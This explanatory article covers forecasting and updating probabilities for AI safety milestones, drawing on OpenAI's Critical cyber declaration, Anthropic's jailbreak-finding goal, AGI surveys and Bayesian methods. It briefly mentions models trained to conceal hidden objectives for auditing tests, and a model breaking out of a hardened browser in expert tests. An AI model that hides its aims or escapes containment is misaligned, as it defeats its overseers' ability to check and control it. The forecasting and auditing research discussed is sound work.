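# Revising probability estimates for AI safety milestones as models and data change

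## What is being forecast: milestones, probabilities and dates

Forecasting in AI safety means assigning probabilities to future events that bear on how dangerous AI systems are or how well people can control them. Researchers, companies and survey panels estimate when an AI system will be able to carry out a serious cyberattack unaided, when AI will take over most programming, or whether a method for catching hidden aims in an AI system will work when tested. They revise these estimates often because new AI systems are released and the tools for measuring them change. Readers need to know which event an estimate refers to before they can judge a revision, and forecasters have not always made this clear.

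### Milestones

A milestone is an event defined precisely enough that people can later agree whether and when it happened. Forecasters call the written rule for deciding this the resolution criteria. "OpenAI announces that one of its models has reached the company's top level of cyber risk" is a milestone. "AI becomes dangerous to computer networks" is too vague, because people who saw the same events could disagree about whether it had happened.

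OpenAI made that announcement in *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, declaring that its model Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity threshold of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities. This is a hazard milestone, meaning that it marks a new danger.

A safeguard milestone marks a protective success. *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic's archive of safety targets it has met or changed, includes a recent example. In February 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set a goal of finding jailbreaks (ways of getting an AI model past its safety filters) at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for reporting them, by 1 January 2027. To test this, Anthropic would report whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than the bounty's. It marked the goal complete as of 6 October 2026. Its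 automated system had attacked three generations of filters on eight bounty questions, beating the best human submission in 23 of the 24 pairings and tying in the other. The reported comparison covered filters against biological weapons, though the goal had also named chemical weapons, and Anthropic both competed and judged the results.

In February Anthropic had expressed "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. Because it gave no number, nobody can work out afterwards how well judged that confidence was. More generally, forecasters have published many numerical probabilities for hazard milestones but far fewer for safeguards.

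### Three forms of forecast, and how to convert them

The simplest forecast is the probability that a milestone will arrive by a fixed date, such as 30% by the end of 2028. A distribution over dates gives this probability for every date t. It is the function F(t) = P(T ≤ t), where T is the date the milestone arrives, and it never decreases as t gets later. A quantile is the date at which F reaches a given probability. The 10% quantile, or 10th percentile, is the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 10% chance of arriving, and the median is the 50% quantile.

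The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), for example, forecasts the arrival of the Automated Coder, which is roughly an AI that could replace the whole programming staff of a leading AI company. Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, put his 10th percentile at mid-2027, his median at mid-2032 and his 90th percentile at 2085. This means he gave the milestone a 10% probability of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085.

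Lifland's forecast also yields a hazard rate, which is the probability per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. He gave a 90% chance that the milestone would not come by mid-2027, and 40 percentage points of that fell in the next five years. At a constant rate, that is about 11% a year. He gave a 50% chance that it would not come by mid-2032, and 40 points of that were spread over more than half a century, or about 3% a year. The median alone does not show this drop. Lifland thought the milestone was fairly likely to come soon, but that if it had not come by the early 2030s, it could well be decades away.

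Some distributions never reach 100% because the event may never happen, and this makes survey results easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of the institute's panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI), very roughly AI that can do nearly all the mental work people get paid for. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. So 2050 is the median only among the futures in which AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by 0.8 gives overall probabilities of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. If the overall probability rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, it passes 50% around 2057. These figures are rough because the medians of a panel's separate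 answers need not combine as one person's answers would.

People's forecasts depend on whether they are asked for a date or a probability, although a perfectly consistent forecaster would read both off the same curve. The AI Futures Project points to a 2023 survey of AI academics in which answers differed hugely between people asked for probabilities by fixed years and people asked for years at fixed probabilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND drafted mostly by language models and checked by its human authors, puts the effect of such framing at ten to fifteen years, with the definition held fixed. A change of that size between two surveys may therefore reflect only a change in the questionnaire.

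The remaining form is a probability conditional on a policy or event. In its delayed second-quarter update of 2026, the AI Futures Project said its forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, a government stepping in to slow it. On that assumption, one of its forecasters gave the Automated Coder a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. To turn the 60% into an unconditional forecast, a reader also needs the probability that the assumption holds and the probability of the milestone if it fails. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30% chance of a serious slowdown, and that a slowdown would cut the chance of the milestone by January 2030 to 20%. The unconditional figure is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%. Slowdowns have already happened, though only short ones. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical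 capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the company's training and a longer hold on its largest planned run.

Sarma and colleagues want more conditional forecasts. They argue that a decision-maker who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening knows little about whether a given action would change that chance. That seems right, but a conditional forecast does not measure the effect of a policy either. If governments restrict AI only after a bad scare, the probability of disaster could be higher given restrictions than given no restrictions, even though the restrictions help.

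### Three hard cases

OpenAI's cyber threshold looks precise, but the company was at first unsure whether Astra met it. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every severity level, in many well-defended real-world critical systems without human intervention. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. On 18 August it wrote that Astra "may have" the capability, and on 1 September it declared the threshold met.

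Suppose a forecaster had asked in July whether an OpenAI model would reach Critical by 31 August. If the question is judged by declarations, the answer is no, because the declaration came one day after the deadline. If it is judged by what Astra could do, the answer is probably yes, since OpenAI attributed its change of view to further evidence and tests. The phrase "cannot rule out" doesn't settle the question, because it is compatible with a probability of 5% or of 60%. But as a result of the August statement, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model that involved tools. For someone who cares about when precautions begin, 7 August is the better date.

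The published evidence also does not fully establish that Astra met the criteria. OpenAI reported a perfect score on a benchmark of known flaws, but suspected that Astra might have seen the material in training. It then built a new set of 20 recent flaws, and while working on these Astra found and used two previously unknown ones. In expert-led tests, the model broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. This is strong evidence of skill, but whether it amounts to "many" critical systems and "all severity levels" is a judgement. OpenAI made that judgement itself, possibly with evidence it did not publish, and did not specify which of the two conditions Astra had met. Outsiders can confirm that OpenAI made the declaration but cannot easily check whether it was correct.

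The Forecasting Research Institute counts its AGI milestone as reached when more than half of the members of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) agree that AGI exists. Panelists are to define AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in it, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A vote can produce an answer even though the concept is contested, but forecasters are then predicting the panel's judgment, which could differ from whether the definition has been met. Panelists may be slow to recognise AGI or may disagree about whether "every" occupation includes some borderline one, and the panel's membership will have changed by 2050. The wording also varies slightly, as a footnote to the same results describes the milestone as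 AI outperforming "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks", which sets a higher bar for skill and a looser one for coverage.

According to a commenter on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the post that announced the panel, the institute previously reworded part of its report after critics objected that it had presented forecasts of panelists' votes as plain probabilities. In the corrected version, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say in 2030 that AI progress most resembles a "rapid" scenario. This is different from a 23% chance of rapid progress, and it doesn't determine the chance that a majority will choose "rapid". That chance could be anything from zero, if the share is certain to be 23%, to just under 46%, if the share will be either zero or slightly over half.

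The public may never be able to observe whether the Automated Coder milestone has been reached. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) places it at the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. No company is likely to face that choice, so nobody will see which option it prefers. Forecasters could ask executives, but executives have commercial reasons to slant their answers. A footnote to the AI Futures Project's December 2025 account gives a more measurable definition, in which the AIs working alone, on 5% of the company's computing power, are as productive as the human coders working without AI. The two definitions could be met at different times, because a company might keep its engineers past the point of equal productivity for their knowledge of its systems or to avoid lawsuits.

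Forecasters therefore use a measurable proxy, the time horizon. This is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human rather than the AI. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known series, which covers software tasks. In April 2026 the longest 80% time horizon in the series was 1.5 hours, meaning that the best system succeeded on 80% of tasks that take a person that long. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would reach 80% success on tasks of eight hours or more. The median expert answered 2030, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record at forecasting) answered 2028. These dates are hard to convert into a forecast for the Automated Coder, because the AI Futures Project says it does not know which time horizon corresponds to that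 milestone, or whether any finite one does.

### What can change between two forecasts

A forecast may change because the evidence, the forecasting model or the question has changed. The forecasting model is the explicit calculation that turns data and assumptions into a probability.

The standard reason to revise a probability is new evidence. The probability before taking the evidence into account is the prior, and the probability afterward is the posterior. On 8 May 2026, while the Forecasting Research Institute's survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its series, with an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The institute had asked panelists how high the 80% time horizon would go by the end of the year, and the median expert's answer was 3.4 hours. A panelist who had answered in April and looked again on 9 May would have had good reason to raise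 the estimate, even though the question and the method of reasoning had not changed.

A forecast can also change without new data, when the forecaster finds a mistake in the calculation or a better way to do it. The AI Futures Project reported in December 2025 that improvements to its forecasting model had shifted its views more than new data had.

Changes to the question are the easiest to overlook, because the label often stays the same. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, and for the full automation of labour it was 2116. A forecaster who switched from one definition to the other while calling both "AGI" would appear to have revised their estimate by 69 years. Differences in definition don't explain every disagreement. The same review describes people with similar training, in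 the same organisations and looking at the same data, who still reach very different conclusions.

Safeguard goals also change. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) lists twelve updates to the company's goals between April and October 2026. Anthropic moved one security deadline from 15 May to 30 September and reworded the rule on when it must update the published principles for Claude's behaviour. On 19 October it retired a goal that had been due on 1 October. Part of that goal was to test its methods for assessing alignment, probably on AI models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. Anthropic had done some of this, "though not as extensively as we had intended". A forecaster who had given 70% to "goal met by 1 October" would struggle to say whether the event happened.

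### An invented example

A simpler, invented example makes the arithmetic of revision easier to follow. Suppose that on 1 January 2026 a forecaster gives a 30% probability to this milestone: by 31 December 2028, independent auditors will correctly identify the planted hidden objective in at least nine of ten test models. The test models are AI models that researchers have deliberately trained to pursue an objective and conceal it. The auditors do not work for the developer and do not know the objectives beforehand. They examine all ten models in a single test and name an objective for each, and the researchers who planted the objectives check the answers.

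If the hazard rate is constant, a 30% chance over three years is about 11.2% a year, because an 88.8% chance each year of the milestone not arriving compounds to 70% over three years. The rate is a little above 10% because in the second and third years it applies only to cases where the milestone has not yet arrived. On the same assumption, the forecaster's median date would fall in late 2031. But a 30% forecast doesn't imply a constant rate. Someone convinced that auditing will either succeed by the end of 2028 or never succeed could also give 30%, and would have no median date.

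## Updating on evidence, and on the absence of an event

The forecaster in the auditing example starts 2026 at 30%. Suppose a research group announces in the first week of January that auditors in a smaller trial found the planted objective in three of four test models. This result should raise the forecaster's probability, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the amount.

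### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule is easiest to use with odds, which set the probability that something will happen against the probability that it won't. A probability of 30% is odds of 3 to 7. The forecaster then has to judge how probable the trial result was if the milestone will arrive by the end of 2028, and how probable it was if it won't. Say the answers are 60% and 20%. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Here it is 3. The rule is

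posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

so odds of 3 to 7 become 9 to 7, and the probability rises to 9/16, or about 56%.

Forecasters can easily forget to estimate how likely a result would be if the milestone were not on its way, and so mistake weak evidence for strong. Suppose they would see a result 90% of the time if the milestone were on its way and 80% of the time otherwise. The likelihood ratio is only 1.125, so an estimate of 30% should rise to only 32 or 33%.

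Suppose a second group reports a similar success a few days later, and its result alone would also have a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying again gives odds of 27 to 7, or 79%. This is correct only if the two results are independent given that the milestone will arrive, and also given that it won't. If both groups used the same four test models, the results are not independent, because those models may have hidden their objectives badly, which would have made the second group likely to succeed whether or not the milestone will arrive. Multiplying by 3 again would then count much of the same evidence twice. The forecaster should instead estimate how probable the second success was given the first, both if the milestone will arrive and if it won't. If those probabilities are 91% and 70%, the second ratio is 1.3, and the odds go from 9 to 7 to 11.7 to 7, or about 63%.

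Much of the evidence about AI overlaps in this way. If two forecasting groups raise their estimates because METR published a longer time horizon, a reader who has already accounted for METR's figure will learn little from either group. For the auditing forecaster, a third success on a new set of test models would be more informative than several more on the old set.

### When nothing happens

Suppose instead that no trial results appear and the milestone has not been reached by 1 January 2027. The deadline is still the end of 2028, so only 24 of the original 36 months remain.

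If the hazard rate is a known constant, λ per month, the probability that the milestone does not arrive within t months is e^(−λt). The original 30% gives e^(−36λ) = 0.7, so λ is about 0.0099, or roughly 1% a month. The chance that the milestone arrives in the remaining 24 months is then 1 − 0.7^(24/36), or about 21%.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The forecaster had put about 11 of the original 30 percentage points in the first year, leaving 19 for later. The first year therefore had a 63% chance (19 out of 30) of passing without the milestone if it was going to arrive by the end of 2028, and a 100% chance if it was not. The likelihood ratio for a year without the milestone is 0.63. Multiplying the original odds of 3 to 7 by this ratio gives odds of about 1.9 to 7, or a probability of 21%.

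In this calculation, the probability fell only because less time is left. The forecaster has learned nothing about how hard auditing is, so a forecast for "the next 36 months" would still be 30%. In practice, nobody knows the rate, and a year without success is some evidence that it is low. Davidson (2021) illustrates this with a button in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. A coin toss has determined whether the button makes a popping sound on 80% of presses or on 1%, so the chance of a pop on the first press is 40.5%. If that press is silent, the 1% setting becomes far more likely, and the chance of a pop on the next press drops to about 14%.

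For a rate that could take any positive value, the convenient choice of prior is a gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ). The average rate is a/b. The number a, called the shape, controls how uncertain the forecaster is, with smaller values meaning more uncertainty. Two facts make it convenient:

- Averaging e^(−λt) over the distribution gives the probability of t months without the event as (b/(b + t))^a.
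- Updating on s silent months means multiplying the density by e^(−λs). The result is another gamma distribution, with the same a and with b + s in place of b.

Together they give the chance of the event in the next m months, after s months of silence:

1 − ((b + s)/(b + s + m))^a

If a = 1, the starting forecast of 30% requires b/(b + 36) = 0.7, so b is 84 months. After 12 months without the event, the chance that it happens in the remaining 24 is 1 − 96/120, or 20%. The forecast falls further when the shape is smaller, as the following figures show, with every row starting at 30%.

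| Belief about the rate | By end of 2028, after 12 silent months | By end of 2028, after 24 silent months | Within the next 36 months, after 12 silent months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known constant | 21% | 11% | 30% |
| Gamma, a = 1 | 20% | 10% | 27% |
| Gamma, a = 0.5 | 19% | 9% | 25% |
| Gamma, a = 0.1 | 10% | 4% | 12% |

The last row describes someone who thinks that auditing will either work almost at once or take a very long time. A single year without the event nearly rules out the first possibility. For someone with the more moderate uncertainty of a = 1, most of the fall in probability still comes from having less time left, and only about one percentage point comes from learning about the rate. A year without the event also moves the median date later, even when the forecaster has made no mistake.

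These figures assume that the milestone was about as likely to come early as late. If auditors can't run the full ten-model test before 2028, the milestone could not have happened in 2026, so the forecast should stay at 30% after that year passes without it. If the forecaster had split the 30 percentage points into 2, 8 and 20 over the three years, a first year without the milestone lowers the forecast only to 28/98, or about 29%.

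Hazard milestones often have this rising shape, and *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the mistake of ignoring it. A doctor warns a patient that 100 mg of an experimental drug may not be safe, then says the same of 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient takes all three doses without harm, decides the doctor is a fraud, and dies of 1,000 mg. The essay attributes the same reasoning to critics of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. They argued that worriers had been wrong about AI systems trained with 10^23 and 10^24 arithmetic operations, so their warnings about 10^25 could be ignored.

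The higher the probability a warning attached to disaster, the more trust it should lose when no disaster occurs. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to two theories, one that puts the chance of disaster at 2% for each new step and another that puts it at zero. Three safe steps should lower the forecaster's confidence in the first theory only from 50% to 48.5%. If that theory had put the chance at 90% per step, the same three steps should lower that confidence to about 0.1%.

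### Where the starting rate comes from

The auditing forecaster assumed 30%. An event that has never happened has no past frequency to use as an estimate, and the oldest proposal for handling this is Laplace's rule of succession. The rule assumes that the event has the same unknown probability on every trial, and that every value of that probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the outset. After N trials without the event, the chance that it happens on the next is 1/(N + 2). Laplace applied the rule to sunrise, which had never failed to happen. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* gives his result as odds of about 1,826,251 to 1 that the sun would rise tomorrow, given that it had risen every day for 5,000 years. It also points out that people who know some physics have no reason to treat every frequency of sunrise as equally likely.

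Davidson first applies the rule to AGI, here meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and no more expensively. The field of AI began in 1956, so by 2020 it had gone 64 years without achieving AGI. The rule then gives a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and about a 20% chance over the 16 years to 2036.

But the same calculation implies that in 1956 AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance of arriving within ten. Nobody familiar with ambitious research projects should have believed that. The answer also depends on what counts as a trial. With two-year trials, the ten-year figure is 83%, and with monthly trials it is 99%.

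In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) propose a correction for the second problem. If an event has not happened in n years, their rule gives a probability of m/(n + m) that it will happen in the next m years, whether time is counted in years or months. For AGI in 2020, with n = 64 and m = 16, that is 16/80, again 20%. The rule doesn't help at the very start of an effort, when n is close to zero and the formula gives near certainty.

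Davidson's own remedy is to choose the probability of success on the first trial by looking at comparable efforts. If that probability is 1/N, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is

1/(N + n/v)

where v, the number of "virtual successes", sets how firmly the forecaster holds the starting estimate. Davidson prefers values of v between 0.5 and 1. With v = 1 this is the gamma calculation again, in discrete steps. The auditing forecaster's b of 84 months corresponds to a first-month probability of 1 in 85, and both methods give exactly the same figures for every later month.

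Davidson's central choice for the chance of AGI in the first year is 1 in 300. Sixty-four years of failure lower that annual chance to 1 in 364, which gives about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. The same record lowers a high starting estimate much more. Under Laplace's rule, it cuts the annual chance from 1 in 2 to 1 in 66.

The obvious objection is that the forecaster's choice of comparisons and of starting date determines the answer. Davidson's sensitivity figures for the chance of AGI by 2036 make it possible to check:

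| First-year probability | Counting from 2000 | From 1956 | From 1650 | From 5000 BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 19% | 12% | 3.7% | 0.23% |
| 1/100 | 12% | 8.9% | 3.3% | 0.22% |
| 1/300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 2.3% | 0.22% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.20% |

The starting date matters less than it first appears. The tiny figures on the right come from giving a year in the Bronze Age the same chance of producing AGI as a year in the twentieth century. When Davidson weights each year by its technological progress, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 counts as only about 139 modern years, and the figure in the 1/300 row rises from 0.22% to 3.1%.

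The objection is much stronger against the reference class, meaning the set of past cases that the forecaster treats as comparable. Famous mathematical conjectures suggest a first-year probability of about 1 in 170. Technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build suggest anything from 1 in 50 to 1 in 3,000, depending on how optimistically one reads the record. Davidson lists eleven such efforts that succeeded, taking a median of 75 years, but the list leaves out the fields that failed. A first-year probability of 1 in 50 gives a 12% chance of AGI by 2036, while 1 in 3,000 gives 0.5%. Replacing calendar years with growth in research effort raises the central estimate from 4% to 8%, and replacing them with growth in computing power raises it to 15%. Davidson's overall figure is 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%, and he says the inputs are highly subjective.

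Critics also object to the structure. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a LessWrong discussion, objects that technology improves, so later years should have a better chance than earlier ones. A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* says that a "first trial" of AGI is too vague to have a sensible probability. Davidson replies that nobody has to believe in trials, which are a way of producing a distribution over the total effort required. He expects that other reasonable distributions with similar inputs would change the result by less than a factor of two.

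Davidson's method seems defensible as a starting point that deliberately ignores everything known about how AI systems work. His more dependable finding is that the failure to build AGI by 2020 could not by itself justify a probability much below 5% for AGI by 2036, so anyone with a lower estimate must have been very sceptical before the work began. Adding five more years of failure, to 2025, lowers his central estimate from 8.0% to 4.6%. In the simplest version, with a first-year probability of 1 in 300, the same five years lower the chance from 4.2% to 2.9%, nearly all because fewer years remain before 2036. The annual chance hardly changes, from 1 in 364 to 1 in 369. A forecaster of blind auditing tests could use the same formulas, but would have far fewer past cases from which to choose a first-year probability.

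### Evidence that may not be true

So far the forecaster has known for certain what the evidence was. Suppose now that the January trial result comes second-hand, and the forecaster is only 80% sure that the auditors passed without inside knowledge. Treating the report as true overstates its weight, and ignoring it wastes information. Jeffrey's rule, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, takes an average instead:

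new P(H) = P(H given E) × q + P(H given not-E) × (1 − q)

Here H is the milestone, E is a genuine pass, and q is the forecaster's new probability for E. With the earlier likelihoods of 60% and 20%, the milestone's probability would be 56% given a genuine pass. It would be about 18% without one, because failing the trial is twice as probable if the milestone isn't coming. With q = 0.8, the weighted average is 0.8 × 56% + 0.2 × 18%, or about 48%.

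The 80% has to be a considered judgement about the trial, not a general impression that the source is right four times in five. Before any report, the forecaster's numbers implied a 32% chance of a pass. If a report like this one is nine times as likely after a genuine pass as after anything else, Bayes' rule raises the 32% to 81%, so a forecaster might reasonably settle on about 80%. The update also assumes that the report affects the milestone's probability only through the trial. If the publicity would bring auditing more money, the forecaster should count that effect separately.

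Astra's perfect score on known software flaws is evidence of this type, because OpenAI suspected that the model's training data included some of them. So are most capability measurements, since they contain some error.

### Evidence that somebody chose to publish

King (2026) remarks in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that the physical world does not try to deceive experimenters, whereas people in business and politics may. Much of the evidence about AI safety comes from companies with an interest in how it looks, so the published figures may be misleading as a whole even if each one is accurate.

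The remedy is to ask how likely the forecaster was to see this result, given how the publisher decides what to release. The small auditing trial had a 60% chance of success if the milestone is coming and 20% if it isn't. Suppose the developer quietly ran five independent trials and announced only the best. The chance of at least one success is then 99% if the milestone is coming and 67% if it isn't. The likelihood ratio falls from 3 to about 1.5, and the forecast should rise from 30% to 39% instead of 56%. If a developer publishes every result, the full ratio applies to each success.

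When developers choose which results to announce, the lack of an announcement is also evidence. If outsiders know that a developer ran one trial and that it always announces successes, then hearing nothing means the trial failed, and the forecast should drop to 18%. This is why it helps when companies announce goals beforehand. Because Anthropic had published its jailbreak-finding goal and a deadline in February, outsiders would have noticed if no result had followed. They could not have noticed a missing result from a test they had never heard of.

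Bad news is also filtered before forecasters see it. *Against learning from dramatic events*, another Astral Codex Ten essay, describes a hypothetical community of 10,000 people. In surveys, about 5% of people admit to having sexually harassed someone, and the essay's guess for the true share is about 10%, which would mean 1,000 people in this community. A news story about one of them is compatible with almost any rate, because every community of that size has cases for a journalist to find. Similarly, a single alarming transcript from an AI system that has held millions of conversations can prove that a behaviour is possible, but to estimate how common it is, a forecaster needs to know how many conversations people searched.

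### Dramatic events

The same essay argues more broadly that even very large events should usually change forecasts only a little. Its main example is whether COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. Suppose someone gives even odds to two theories, one putting the chance of a pandemic from a lab leak at 33% per decade and the other at 10%. Their combined forecast is about 21% per decade. If they learn that COVID was a lab leak, the forecast for the next decade rises to about 27.5%. If they learn that it wasn't, it falls to about 20%. Someone who would ban research that risks such leaks at 27.5% should probably want to ban it at 20% too.

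The evidence in this example has a likelihood ratio of 3.3, slightly more than in the auditing trial, and raises confidence in the more worrying theory from 50% to about 77%. The forecast still moves little because both theories already allowed for lab leaks and differ only in how often they predict them. If every theory had given the event the same probability, the ratio would be 1 and the forecast should not move, however shocking the event. A forecaster whose theories all predicted that some AI model would reach OpenAI's Critical level in 2026 can mark that milestone as reached when the company announces it, and still have almost no reason to revise a forecast of what comes afterwards.

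This depends on having already held such theories. If the forecaster instead gives only a 10% weight to the 33% theory and a 90% weight to a theory that puts the chance of a leak at 1% per decade, the forecast starts at about 4%, and one confirmed leak raises it to 26%. The essay allows for such cases by making exceptions for events that people had thought extremely unlikely and for events that expose a deeper flaw in their understanding. It also acknowledges that a scandal can matter a great deal for coordination, because people who already wanted to act discover that others will join them. So an accident might barely change the forecast of danger and still justify a large revision to the chance of new regulation.

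Advice to discount recent events is easy to misuse. *Against Recent Events*, an essay on the blog Bet On It, agrees that most recent events mean little compared with the whole of history, but says that most people who play them down do so because they dislike what the events seem to show. Someone who claims after an accident to have expected it is more believable if they wrote down a probability beforehand and are equally unmoved by surprises that favour their side.

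Even an honest forecaster can go wrong by considering each event separately and dismissing it. An event with a likelihood ratio of 1.3 moves a 30% estimate only to 36%, which is easy to dismiss as noise. Five independent events of that strength have a combined ratio of 3.7 and should move the estimate to 61%.

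## Progress that is only partly observed

The auditing forecaster had to interpret one trial result at a time, but people who forecast dangerous capabilities mostly work from a long series of test scores. Each score is an imperfect measurement of the real level of capability or safety, which nobody can observe directly. Statisticians call this underlying level the hidden state. To predict when it will cross a threshold, a forecaster has to estimate where it is now and how fast it is growing.

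### A hidden level and a noisy test

A state-space model does this with two equations, one for how the hidden level grows and one for how a test reports it:

level: xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + g + wₜ

reading: yₜ = xₜ + vₜ

Here xₜ is the hidden level in quarter t, g is the average growth per quarter, and wₜ is the random amount by which growth in that quarter differs from the average. The test result is yₜ, and vₜ is its error. Both wₜ and vₜ make scores fluctuate, but only wₜ has a lasting effect. For example, the gain from an unexpected improvement in training methods belongs in wₜ because later AI systems keep it. If a test happens to contain questions that suit one AI system, the advantage belongs in vₜ and is gone at the next test. A forecaster who mistakes a lucky test for a better method will raise the forecast too far and then have to lower it.

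If both kinds of randomness follow bell curves, the Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, applies Bayes' rule exactly. It moves the estimate part of the way towards each new reading:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (reading − old estimate)

K = old variance / (old variance + reading variance)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. Suppose a forecaster believes the hidden level is 8, with a standard deviation of 1, and a test with a standard deviation of 2 then gives a reading of 10. K is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, so the new estimate is 8.4. If the test had a standard deviation of 0.5, K would be 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8, and the same reading would move the estimate to 9.6.

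Suppose also that a hazard milestone is reached when the hidden level passes 10. After the rough test, the filter gives about a 4% chance that this has already happened, and after the accurate test, 19%. Both are lower than the one-half chance that someone might estimate by taking the reading at face value, because the forecaster had good reason beforehand to think the level was lower.

The filter also forecasts future levels. After the rough test, the variance of the forecaster's estimate is 0.8. If average growth is 1 per quarter and the random part of growth has a variance of 0.2, then a quarter later the estimate is 9.4 with a variance of 1, and the chance that the level is above 10 is 27%. After another quarter without a test, that chance is 64%. The assumed growth rate matters more here than the latest test result. If average growth were only 0.5 per quarter, the chance after two quarters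 would be 29%.

The random part of growth also determines how much weight new readings should get. In this example, each test lowers the variance from 1 to 0.8 and each quarter of growth raises it back to 1, so the forecaster always moves a fifth of the way towards a new reading. A forecaster who assumed perfectly steady growth would give each reading less weight than the one before. After ten readings, the next would get a weight of only 1/15, and the forecaster would be very slow to notice if progress then changed.

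### One level from many benchmarks

The example used a single test that stays useful for years. Real benchmarks do not, because AI systems soon answer nearly everything on them correctly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, therefore estimates one hidden level from many benchmarks and publishes it as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho and colleagues set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* in December 2025. They give each AI system a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assume that

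expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

An AI system whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on that benchmark. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the published scores together.

Benchmarks can be compared because some AI systems have been tested on more than one. If α = 1 and system A scores 50% on an old benchmark and 12% on a new one, the new benchmark is two units harder. System B scores 88% on the old benchmark and 50% on the new one, so it is two units more capable than A. System C has been tested only on the new benchmark and scores 73%, which puts it one unit above B and three above A, although A and C may have no useful test in common. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

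This is the measurement part of a state-space model. Ho and colleagues make no assumption about how capability grows over time, so a forecaster can look for changes in the index's rate of growth without having assumed them. They do assume that one number describes each AI system well enough. A system that is excellent at mathematics and poor at office work gets a middling score that describes neither ability. The formula also becomes uninformative near the top of a benchmark. With α = 1, a system three units above a benchmark should score 95% and a system four units above it 98%, a difference that a few faulty questions could hide.

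No public series of comparable length exists for safeguards.

### When the growth rate may have changed

Epoch found that the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. This change is easier to see in hindsight than it was at the time. Suppose that in April 2024 a forecaster gave a 10% chance that growth had just risen to 15 points a year, and that a measured gain has a standard deviation of 3 points. The gains below are invented, but close to what the faster rate would produce.

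| Months since April 2024 | Gain expected at old rate | Gain expected at new rate | Measured gain | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 7.5 | 7 | 1.6 | 15% |
| 12 | 8 | 15 | 14 | 7 | 44% |
| 18 | 12 | 22.5 | 21 | 79 | 90% |

So even when growth nearly doubles, this forecaster needs more than a year to become confident that it has. Until then, the best forecast mixes the two rates. After 12 months, its average would be about 11 points a year, a rate that neither theory predicts.

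A forecaster with no particular new growth rate in mind usually treats growth as another hidden state that changes slightly at random each quarter: gₜ = gₜ₋₁ + uₜ. When a score is higher than predicted, the filter attributes part of the difference to test noise, part to an unusually large gain that quarter and part to faster growth. It attributes a single high score mostly to the first two, but several in a row will raise the estimate of g.

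Dating a change after the event is also difficult, because someone who tries every possible date will find one that makes the change look impressive. When Anthropic fitted a break to its own version of the index in spring 2026, the estimated growth rate rose by a factor of 1.9 with the break at its model Opus 4.5, and by a factor of 4.3 with the break at Opus 4.6. The higher figure rested on about two months of progress and one very strong new model, Mythos Preview. That model could have been a one-off jump, which belongs in wₜ and does not change the growth rate, or the start of a faster trend. Distinguishing between the two would require results from later models.

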